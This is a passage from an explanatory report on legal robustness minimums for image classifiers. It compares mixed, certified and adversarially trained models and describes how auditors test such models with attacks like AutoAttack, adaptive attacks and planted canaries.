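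Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest accuracy gap of any robust CIFAR-10 model on the ℓ∞ track, 4.27 points below the best standard model's 99.50%. But that gap matches adaptive smoothing, which has 95.23% accuracy, while the gap for MixedNUTS is 4.31 points. The smallest gaps on the other two ℓ∞ tracks also match mixtures, with adaptive smoothing at 10.87 points on CIFAR-100 and MixedNUTS at 9.52 on ImageNet.

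### Tuning to a pair of minimums

With a fixed α, a developer can raise the weight until robust accuracy reaches its minimum and then check clean accuracy. With adaptive smoothing, the developer can move the lower end of α's range in the same way. MixedNUTS has four settings, and Bai and colleagues choose them with a search that closely resembles a joint requirement. It looks for the highest clean accuracy that still keeps a chosen share β of the robust component's robust accuracy:

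1. Run the robust model on 1,000 labelled pictures and save its scores for the ones it gets wrong.
2. Attack the robust model on the same pictures, looking for the smallest margin, and save its scores for the ones it still gets right.
3. Try 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each, find the margin that a share β of the pictures from step 2 reach or exceed, and set α so that (1 − α)/α equals it.
4. Keep the combination for which the fewest errors from step 1 reach that margin.

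On one GPU, the attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop, and a developer can repeat it for a new β without repeating the attack.

Suppose a rule for CIFAR-100 requires 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy. The robust component has 42.67% robust accuracy, so β should be at least 40/42.67, or 93.7%. A higher β would be safer, because all three published mixtures fell slightly short of their robust accuracy targets. With β at 98.5%, the mixture reached 69.7% on CIFAR-10 against a target of about 70.0%, and 41.8% on CIFAR-100 against 42.0%. With β at 99%, it reached 58.5% on ImageNet against 59.0%. One likely reason is that the search for the mixture uses attacks on the robust model before reshaping, which may not be the strongest attacks after reshaping.

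The number of tuning pictures also matters. On a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, settings tuned on 300 pictures gave 83.0% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy, almost the same as settings tuned on 1,000. Settings tuned on 100 gave 85.1% and 39.5%, which fails the rule.

If no setting meets both minimums, the developer has to replace a component. In these results the mixture is always less robust than its robust component, so that component should exceed the robustness minimum by some margin. The CIFAR-10 mixture narrowly misses the earlier pair of minimums, 95% accuracy and 70% robustness. The leaderboard's most robust model, a WideResNet-94-16, would probably make a better component, as long as it is also much more confident when right than when wrong.

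### What an auditor has to check

An auditor has to attack the whole mixture, because attacks on one component can miss perturbations that fool the combination. Standard tools can also fail because the all-or-nothing step has no useful gradient and the reshaping is nearly flat for low scores. Bai and colleagues built a smooth stand-in for the mixture and used its gradient to guide the attack. On CIFAR-100, measured robust accuracy was 42.97% when the stand-in included the full reshaping and 41.80% when the stand-in mostly bypassed the reshaping.

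In the weaker test, AutoAttack's random search, which needs no gradient, fooled the classifier on 12 pictures that the gradient-based attacks had missed, a sign that the gradients were misleading. But AutoAttack warns of an unreliable result only if random search lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 percentage points, and 12 pictures out of 10,000 lowered it by 0.12. An auditor who relied on the warning would have missed that the test overstated robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

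*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a more serious case. Its method combines an ordinary classifier, which is precise but fragile, with one that compares a picture's features to typical examples of each category. An early version seemed to resist attacks, but only because it relied on the ordinary classifier's choice of a single top category, which is much like the all-or-nothing output in MixedNUTS. The final version adds a trained component that mixes the two classifiers, and it has its own testing protocol.

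Freezing the settings is especially important for mixtures. The CIFAR-10 components would score 98.50% on the accuracy test at α = 0 and 71.07% on the robustness test at α = 1. No single setting gives both results, but changing α is enough to switch between them, without changing any weights. The auditor should therefore record α, s, p and c along with both networks. Adaptive smoothing can still comply, since α may vary between pictures as long as the network that sets it stays the same.

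MixedNUTS needs only a label from the standard component, so that component could be another company's online service. That company might update its model without notice, which could change the clean accuracy after the test. Pictures on which the robust model has a large enough margin would stay safe, but others that survived the original attacks might not. A rule could require the maker to host both components or to repeat the tests after every update.

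The test must also exclude the pictures used for tuning. Bai and colleagues tuned on 1,000 pictures from each evaluation set. On the CIFAR datasets, accuracy on those pictures was about the same as on the rest. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 60.8% on the tuning pictures and 57.9% on the others. They attribute the difference to the small number of pictures per category, and chance could explain much of it, but testing only on fresh pictures would avoid this uncertainty.

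### The cost of two models

A mixture needs the memory and computation of both components. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS uses 25% more computation per image and 87% more parameters than its robust component. On ImageNet both figures roughly double. This may not matter on a server, but it could rule out a mixture on a camera with a small chip.

A developer could instead use the extra computation for a larger robust network. Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network as large as the mixture and saw no improvement. But the comparison is weak because they kept the original training schedule, which they say was probably unsuitable for the larger size. The 2025 vision transformer described earlier, which is a single network, has since beaten MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS is still 0.6 points ahead on clean accuracy but 2.3 points behind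 under attack.

Some later methods lose the advantage of using finished networks. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) mix two models that each consist of several specialised subnetworks. They make one additional subnetwork robust, derive certified bounds for the mixture, and then train both models together. They report that joint training improves both accuracy and robustness over training the models separately. Replacing one component later would presumably require repeating some of that training.

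## Certified classifiers: robustness shown by proof

Most of the robust accuracies in the last three sections were measured against particular attacks, so a better attack could lower them, as happened to the MeanSparse models. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call the cycle of defences and stronger attacks a "cat-and-mouse game".

The proofs behind certified accuracy cover all changes within the budget, including those that no existing attack would find. This suits a legal minimum, because a new attack can't make a certified product fail later and the regulator doesn't have to choose the attacks. A false certificate is also easy to expose. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample within the certified radius refutes it, whereas a measured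 score already allows for individual failures.

However, certified classifiers are much less accurate than adversarially trained ones at the model clause's perturbation budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method can turn any classifier into one with provable robustness in the ℓ2 norm:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise in every colour value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
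2. Run the original classifier, called the base classifier, on every copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

This works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's perturbation. Noisy copies of a picture look much like noisy copies of a slightly altered version, so the share of copies that get each label can't change much.

Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and the attacker then moves the picture by δ. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of correct labels falls to

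$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means that ‖δ‖₂ must be smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The formula uses nothing about the base classifier except p, so it works for networks of any size.

In an example with σ = 0.5, the tester labels 100 noisy copies of a picture to guess the winning label, then labels 100,000 new copies to count how often it occurs. If about 90,300 of them get that label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence that its probability p is at least 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the tester can't show that p is above one half, the picture gets no certificate.

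Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius to 1.28 if p stayed the same. But more noise hides more of the picture, so p usually falls, and at p = 0.74 the radius is back to 0.64. For some pictures, the correct label is no longer the most common prediction, which lowers clean accuracy.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reduced this loss in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classification. The table gives their results, in percent, for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The base classifier has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

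| σ | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros result from the limited number of copies. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per picture, and even if all of them get the same label, the largest radius that a tester can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 1.0 instead of 0.5 therefore requires more noise, which here lowers clean accuracy by at least 5.7 points.

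### What the smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, so a developer can't report the base classifier's 88.6% clean accuracy alongside the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

The certificate is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, each picture has up to a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large. Over 10,000 test pictures, that is at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

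Nobody can calculate the label shares exactly, so a classifier in use takes a vote among a limited number of noisy copies of the picture and refuses to answer if the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues' classifier refused 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause many more refusals without leaving the certified radius, by moving a picture to a point where two labels are almost tied.

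The model clause counts refusals as errors, so the standard certificate doesn't prove that the product meets the clause. The tester can fix this by requiring the correct label to keep a share q of the votes instead of a bare majority. The formula above then gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With 100 copies, q must be about 0.8 to make refusals very rare, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.22. With 10,000 copies, q = 0.54 is enough and the radius is 0.59, but the product must run the network 10,000 times for every picture.

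### Bounds that pass through the network

Interval bound propagation gives proofs in the ℓ∞ norm without randomness. It starts with the range of values that the attacker can give each input and calculates a range for every later value in the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how a linear layer with weights W turns ranges with centre c and half-width r into ranges with centre Wc (plus any constant the layer adds) and half-width |W|r. The method applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to both ends of each range.

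A tiny example network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and passes both through a ReLU. The cat score is h₁ and the dog score is 2h₂, so the unaltered input, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, scores 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for dog.

| Value | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 1.20 |
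| h₂ before the ReLU | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.20 to 0.40 |
| h₂ after the ReLU | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.40 |
| Cat score | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 1.20 |
| Dog score | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Guaranteed lead of cat | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| True smallest lead of cat | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At a budget of 0.10, the lowest cat score is above the highest dog score, which proves that the label can't change. At 0.15 the proof fails, although the network is still robust, because the method compares the two scores as if the same input could produce both. In fact, the lowest cat score requires a small x₁ and the highest dog score requires a large x₁.

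A complete verifier, which can always prove or disprove robustness given enough time, splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the lead is 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.10. Otherwise the dog score is zero and the cat score is well above it. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so verifying a large network can take far too long.

### Training a network that a verifier can handle

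*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows that verifiers perform badly on networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. One such seven-layer network had 72.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, couldn't prove it robust on any of the first ten images.

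Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. Training only on the scores at the worst ends of the ranges makes proofs easy but costs a lot of clean accuracy. Newer methods mix this loss with the loss under an ordinary attack. The simplest version, called MTL-IBP, minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}.$$

The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss and at most the interval loss. The weight α sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

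Melis and colleagues replace the attack loss with one that trains the network to give an attacked picture the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the unaltered one. As they lowered α in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. A developer who has to meet minimums for both accuracy and robustness can therefore search for a suitable α, much as with β in TRADES.

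Other settings matter too. Kaulen and colleagues tuned all of them together and found better combinations for most older methods. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, they raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%. Melis and colleagues report higher clean accuracy (40.06%) but lower certified accuracy (28.19%) for their newer method.

Researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. A maker whose product will classify new images, as under the model clause, should therefore expect lower figures than those published.

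### Networks that can't increase distances

A third method builds the guarantee into the network, as in the proof from the first section, by using only layers that cannot move two inputs farther apart. The top score's lead over the second-highest then gives a certified radius. The proof takes only one run of the network and involves no randomness.

Such networks used to be small and inaccurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built much larger ones, with up to two billion weights, from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts of the picture's features. A smaller version, trained with generated pictures, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at ℓ2 radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

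### Which minimums proofs can meet

The table compares some of the best certified results on CIFAR-10 with the results of adversarially trained models from earlier sections at the same budgets. All figures are percentages.

| Budget | Certified method | Clean | Certified | Clean, adversarially trained | Measured robust, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | Interval training with a teacher | 53.69 | 35.84 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
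| ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | Interval training with a teacher | 79.21 | 65.08 | 93.22 | 81.91 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 91.2 | 65.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 |

SortNet is another network that can't increase distances. The first and third rows come from Melis and colleagues' own method, and the last from Carlini and colleagues.

The gap at 8/255 is partly due to network size and training data. Melis and colleagues' teacher, which has the same small architecture as the certified network, reached only 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. Making the network's robustness provable therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. Better verifiers would hardly help, because the certified network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy.

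Progress at this budget has also been slow. With careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues got 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy from plain interval training, a method from 2018.

If a regulator accepted only proofs of robustness, none of these classifiers would come close to the model clause's minimums of 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. Even minimums of 55% clean and 40% robust accuracy would exclude SortNet, because its clean accuracy is 0.16 points too low.

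The same pair of requirements can be met at smaller budgets. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier meets them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. It therefore also meets them at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 2/255 moves the picture at most √3072 × 2/255 = 0.43 in ℓ2 distance, which is within the certified radius. At that ℓ∞ budget, the smoothed classifier has 12 points more clean accuracy than Melis and colleagues' network and about the same certified accuracy, but its proof is statistical and assumes enough noisy copies of each picture to avoid refusals.

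This conversion isn't enough to meet the clause at 8/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has already fallen to 36.4% at a radius of 1.0. None of these classifiers meets either of the stricter pairs from the benchmark section (93% and 70%, or 95% and 70%) at 2/255 or at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

On ImageNet, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on the method of Carlini and colleagues by training the classifier on images that the diffusion model restores badly. It reports 79% clean accuracy, with 74% certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. But the test used 100 images, so the certified figures have a standard error of more than 4 points. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% clean accuracy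 on ImageNet and 32.7% certified at a radius of 1.5, compared with 56% for the 2025 method.

Deterministic proofs do much worse on ImageNet than statistical ones. At a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues' best network has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

A regulator could require both kinds of evidence from one system, for example 60% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 60% measured robust accuracy at 8/255. Different models in the table meet each threshold, but these results don't include one that meets both.

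### ISO/IEC 24029-2

CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the draft European adoption of an international standard, provides a methodology for using formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its scope focuses on how to "select, apply and manage" these methods and mentions no perturbation budget, norm or minimum certified accuracy.

The standard could therefore help a laboratory organise its work, but a regulator would still have to set the numerical requirements. For smoothing, the rule should also state the permitted chance of a false certificate and how many noisy copies of each input the product will use. The European version may take a while, since the catalogue lists it as in development and the last recorded step is the close of a review in January 2023.

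### Small budgets and large bills

The main objection to certified accuracy is that real attackers need not stay within the budget. In Cohen and colleagues' examples, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 25 steps to each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps to each of 1,000. A sticker on a road sign or a slight movement of the camera can easily change an image more than that. If shifting a CIFAR-10 picture sideways by one pixel changes its values by 0.05 on average, the ℓ2 distance is at least 2.8, well beyond the radii in the table above.

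A certificate covers only changes within its budget. Measured robust accuracy has the same weakness, but the word "proof" may make people forget it. Relying on proofs also pushes regulators towards smaller budgets, because classifiers can meet them. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, alters each value by about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A certificate should therefore state its budget, preferably with examples of changes that it doesn't cover.

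The other objection is that certification is slow. In 2019, certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues' more accurate system processes 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second, so certifying all 10,000 test pictures would take one GPU about two weeks. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion-based ones on ImageNet, though it certifies fewer pictures.

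Complete verification is also slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy unchanged.

A regulator can safely allow a time limit on proofs if pictures without a finished proof count as failures. The only mistake a short limit could then cause is failing a good system. If the result was close, the maker could pay for more computing time. But it would have to repeat the proofs after every change to the network, which could discourage makers from releasing improvements.

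## Auditing robustness by attack

Few classifiers come with a useful proof of robustness, so an auditor usually has to attack a classifier and count how often the attacks succeed. But several published defences that looked robust in their developers' tests had almost no robustness against other people's attacks.

### Defences that failed a second test

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 classifiers from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and over 30 for 8.

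Two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers would have met the model clause's minimums of 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, according to their developers' figures. One used adversarial interpolation training and had 90.25% clean accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the published 68.7% to 36.45%. The other used bilateral adversarial training and had 92.82% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. None of the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at 8/255 met both minimums under AutoAttack.

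In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and designed an adaptive attack, meaning one made for a particular defence, against each. All 13 defences were much weaker than claimed. On CIFAR-10, at budgets of about 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for a defence called k-winners-take-all, and from 57% to under 5% for one based on error-correcting codes. Another defence, designed to detect attacked pictures, had reportedly caught 71.4% of them but caught none of those made by the new attack.

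Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, so a maker's statement that it has done so is weak evidence.

The problem continued after 2020. Jung and Szyller cite a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code. The MeanSparse models lost only a few points to stronger attacks, but even a drop that small could turn a narrow pass into a fail.

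### Why a weak classifier can survive an attack

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though harmful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and developers often cause it by accident.

Large scores alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. Suppose a network scores the correct category 5 points above its only rival. The rival's probability is then about 0.7%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no label, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the rival's probability drops to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so projected gradient descent can't move from its starting point.

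Croce and Hein tested a network with this problem. It had 81.30% clean accuracy, and an attack with the usual loss lowered that only to 79.67%. AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. (The developers had used a better attack and published 43.17%.)

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the scores jump, and the gradient describes only the small patch between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each picture, then followed that slope in their attack.

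The defence also undid the benefit of adversarial training, which ordinarily gives the same type of network over 40% robust accuracy. With k-winners-take-all, the attack used in training probably failed too, so the network never learned to resist an effective one.

### Warning signs

An auditor can look for signs of masking in the maker's own results or in a few extra test runs:

- Accuracy stays high at an enormous budget. The defence with error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common categories.
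- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them. Against k-winners-take-all, random search left 20.44% accuracy, while a gradient attack with the usual loss left 39.99%.
- Two similar attacks give very different results. In one paper, an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another, where a difference of a few points would be normal. The code had left out a standard step of the attack.
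- The developers stopped the attack early. One team used 10 steps and published 30.4% robust accuracy for a group of networks that vote together. AutoAttack, whose gradient attacks take 100 steps, left 0.00%.
- The loss jumps up and down during the attack instead of rising steadily.
- The classifier gives different labels to the same unaltered picture. One randomised defence had a 5% to 10% chance of error each time, so an attacker could simply keep resubmitting a picture.

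A defence can fail without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear signs in the paper on the detector that reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. In another case, they thought the developers had done everything right and they expected their own attacks to fail, but choosing a better loss for the attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds:

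1. APGD with the usual loss is projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture found.
2. APGD with a rescaled loss works the same way but isn't affected by large scores. It aims at nine wrong categories in turn.
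3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also for nine categories.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The simplest form of the rescaled loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the correct category's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct category scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300/600, which is the same.

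The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that each attack left on four CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD, usual loss | APGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
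| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result on the classifier by Mądry and colleagues. An auditor who used only APGD with the usual loss would have comfortably passed the two classifiers below it at 60%. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, and random search was the most effective attack.

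AutoAttack is attractive for a legal minimum because its fixed settings make results from different products comparable and prevent a maker from making its product look robust by choosing a poor step size. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new kind of masking. When Croce and Hein ran a longer random search on k-winners-take-all, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures. The adaptive attack that left 0.16% accuracy was run on a different network with the same defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible one.

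*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice and combination of attacks, using AutoAttack's components. The method can produce a better combination of attacks, but it doesn't design a new loss for an unfamiliar defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That may no longer hold, since AI agents can now write and run attack code.

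A rule could require laboratories to run AutoAttack first, then give a tester who has read the code a fixed time, say two weeks, to break the defence. The lower of the two results would count. Results from the second, adaptive test are harder to compare across products, since a product might pass only because its tester was less skilled. Laboratories could reduce this problem by sharing their successful attacks.

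### Planting pictures in the training set

Robust accuracy is an average, so it gives little information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Two classifiers could both have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 even if fooling one on its failing pictures takes a change of nearly 8/255 and fooling the other takes only 1/255.

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed an audit that looks for the easy cases by planting "canaries", training pictures with deliberately wrong labels:

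1. Train a reference network on the original data. For each training picture it labels correctly, find the runner-up category and the correct category's lead over it, m(x).
2. Estimate how small an attacker could make this lead with m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the lead and ‖·‖₁ adds up the sizes of its entries. Choose the pictures with the lowest values, for example 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000.
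3. Replace the labels of these pictures with the runner-up category and train the defended network on the altered data.
4. Take the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel and look for a perturbation that restores the original label.

Severity is how small a perturbation is enough, and coverage is how many canaries an attack can restore. Jung and Szyller separate the two because one audit may find a few severe failures and another many mild ones.

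They tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Three were forms of adversarial training: the original method, TRADES, and MART, which puts more weight on pictures that the network gets wrong. The table gives results with 1% canaries at 8/255. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test pictures that an attack could make the network misclassify.

| Defence | Measured robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary attack success (%) | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries restored (%) | Mean perturbation needed |
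|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 | 3.87/255 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 | 4.41/255 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 | 5.28/255 |

The robust accuracies differ by at most 3 points, while the share of restored canaries ranges from 64% to 91%. The other two defences, randomised smoothing and a form of interval training, come with proofs of robustness. Consistent with the proofs, no attack restored a canary within its certified radius. The average certified radius for smoothing was 0.061 on canaries and 0.449 on ordinary pictures. A small radius on canaries isn't a fault in itself, because their certificates protect false labels.

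Restoring a canary means pushing a mislabelled picture back to its correct label, which is not an error an attacker wants. Jung and Szyller also checked 500 similar training pictures whose labels they had left alone. The network still gave 23.8% of them the runner-up label, and the attack restored 99.2% of those, with an even smaller average perturbation of 2.82/255. Much of the gap between 91% and 37% therefore probably comes from choosing pictures near a boundary, rather than from a weakness that only planted canaries could reveal.

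A canary audit also can't certify a finished product, because the auditor has to train a new network on altered data. With the original method, clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16%. The audit is more useful for comparing training methods. It takes two training runs of about 80 minutes each for this small network, followed by under a minute of attacks.

An auditor could get some of the same information about a finished product by attacking ordinary test pictures at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and reporting how many the product misclassifies at each.

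### Defining the claim and measuring the cost

An audit also has to establish what its attack results are evidence for. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of requirements for robustness audits. They derived 43 requirements from 74 papers, which they selected from 2,890 records. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". In response to comments, they added a 44th requirement about components from outside suppliers.

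One requirement is to define the scope of the claim, including the system's boundary, the disturbances and failures covered, the conditions of use, the assumptions, and any exclusions with reasons. For the melanoma app, the auditor would have to decide whether the claim covers only the network or also the software that crops and compresses the photograph. An attack on the network alone might find perturbations that compression removes, or miss a weakness in the cropping. Written exclusions would also make it harder for the maker to advertise a test at 8/255 as protection against all attacks.

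The auditor should also assess trade-offs by identifying which properties a robustness measure might affect, such as accuracy, cost, fairness or privacy, and comparing them before and after the measure is applied. If a classifier is required to be both accurate and robust, this comparison needs at least four figures: clean accuracy and robust accuracy, each measured before and after.

A comparison like this would have shown that ME-Net, a defence that hides random parts of a picture and reconstructs them, made an adversarially trained classifier less robust. The combination kept 50% accuracy under an attack like the one ME-Net's developers used, but Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 32% by averaging the gradient over 40 random versions of the picture. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. The "before" and "after" tests both need a strong attack, though, or a defence that masks gradients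 will appear to add robustness.

Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated these requirements in real audits. The survey offers modest support, since about 40% of the respondents had less than a year of experience assessing robustness and another 41% had one to three years. They also rated a short statement about identifying "assumptions about robustness trade-offs", so they didn't directly endorse before-and-after tests.

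### What the auditor needs access to

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and the developer's test results.

Black-box access isn't enough to check whether a classifier meets a robustness minimum. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, robust accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher under Square Attack, a black-box attack, than under the full AutoAttack. The two classifiers with interpolation and bilateral training kept over 66% accuracy under Square Attack, so both would have passed the model clause's minimums. A real attacker who starts with only black-box access could make far more than Square Attack's 5,000 queries on one picture, or obtain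 a leaked copy of the weights.

The auditor should also see the code. Tramèr and colleagues found the step missing from one team's attack by reading the code, and they traced the masking in the error-correcting defence to an unstable calculation in that defence's code. If a maker withholds something, Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state how that limits its conclusion.

The test pictures have to stay secret from the maker, because a system trained on them could get nearly perfect scores, as Yang and colleagues' network did. Testing through the maker's online service would reveal the pictures, and thousands of nearly identical queries would reveal the audit. It would be better for the laboratory to run a copy of the system on its own computers or, if the maker won't let the weights leave its site, on an isolated computer there.

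### One version for both tests

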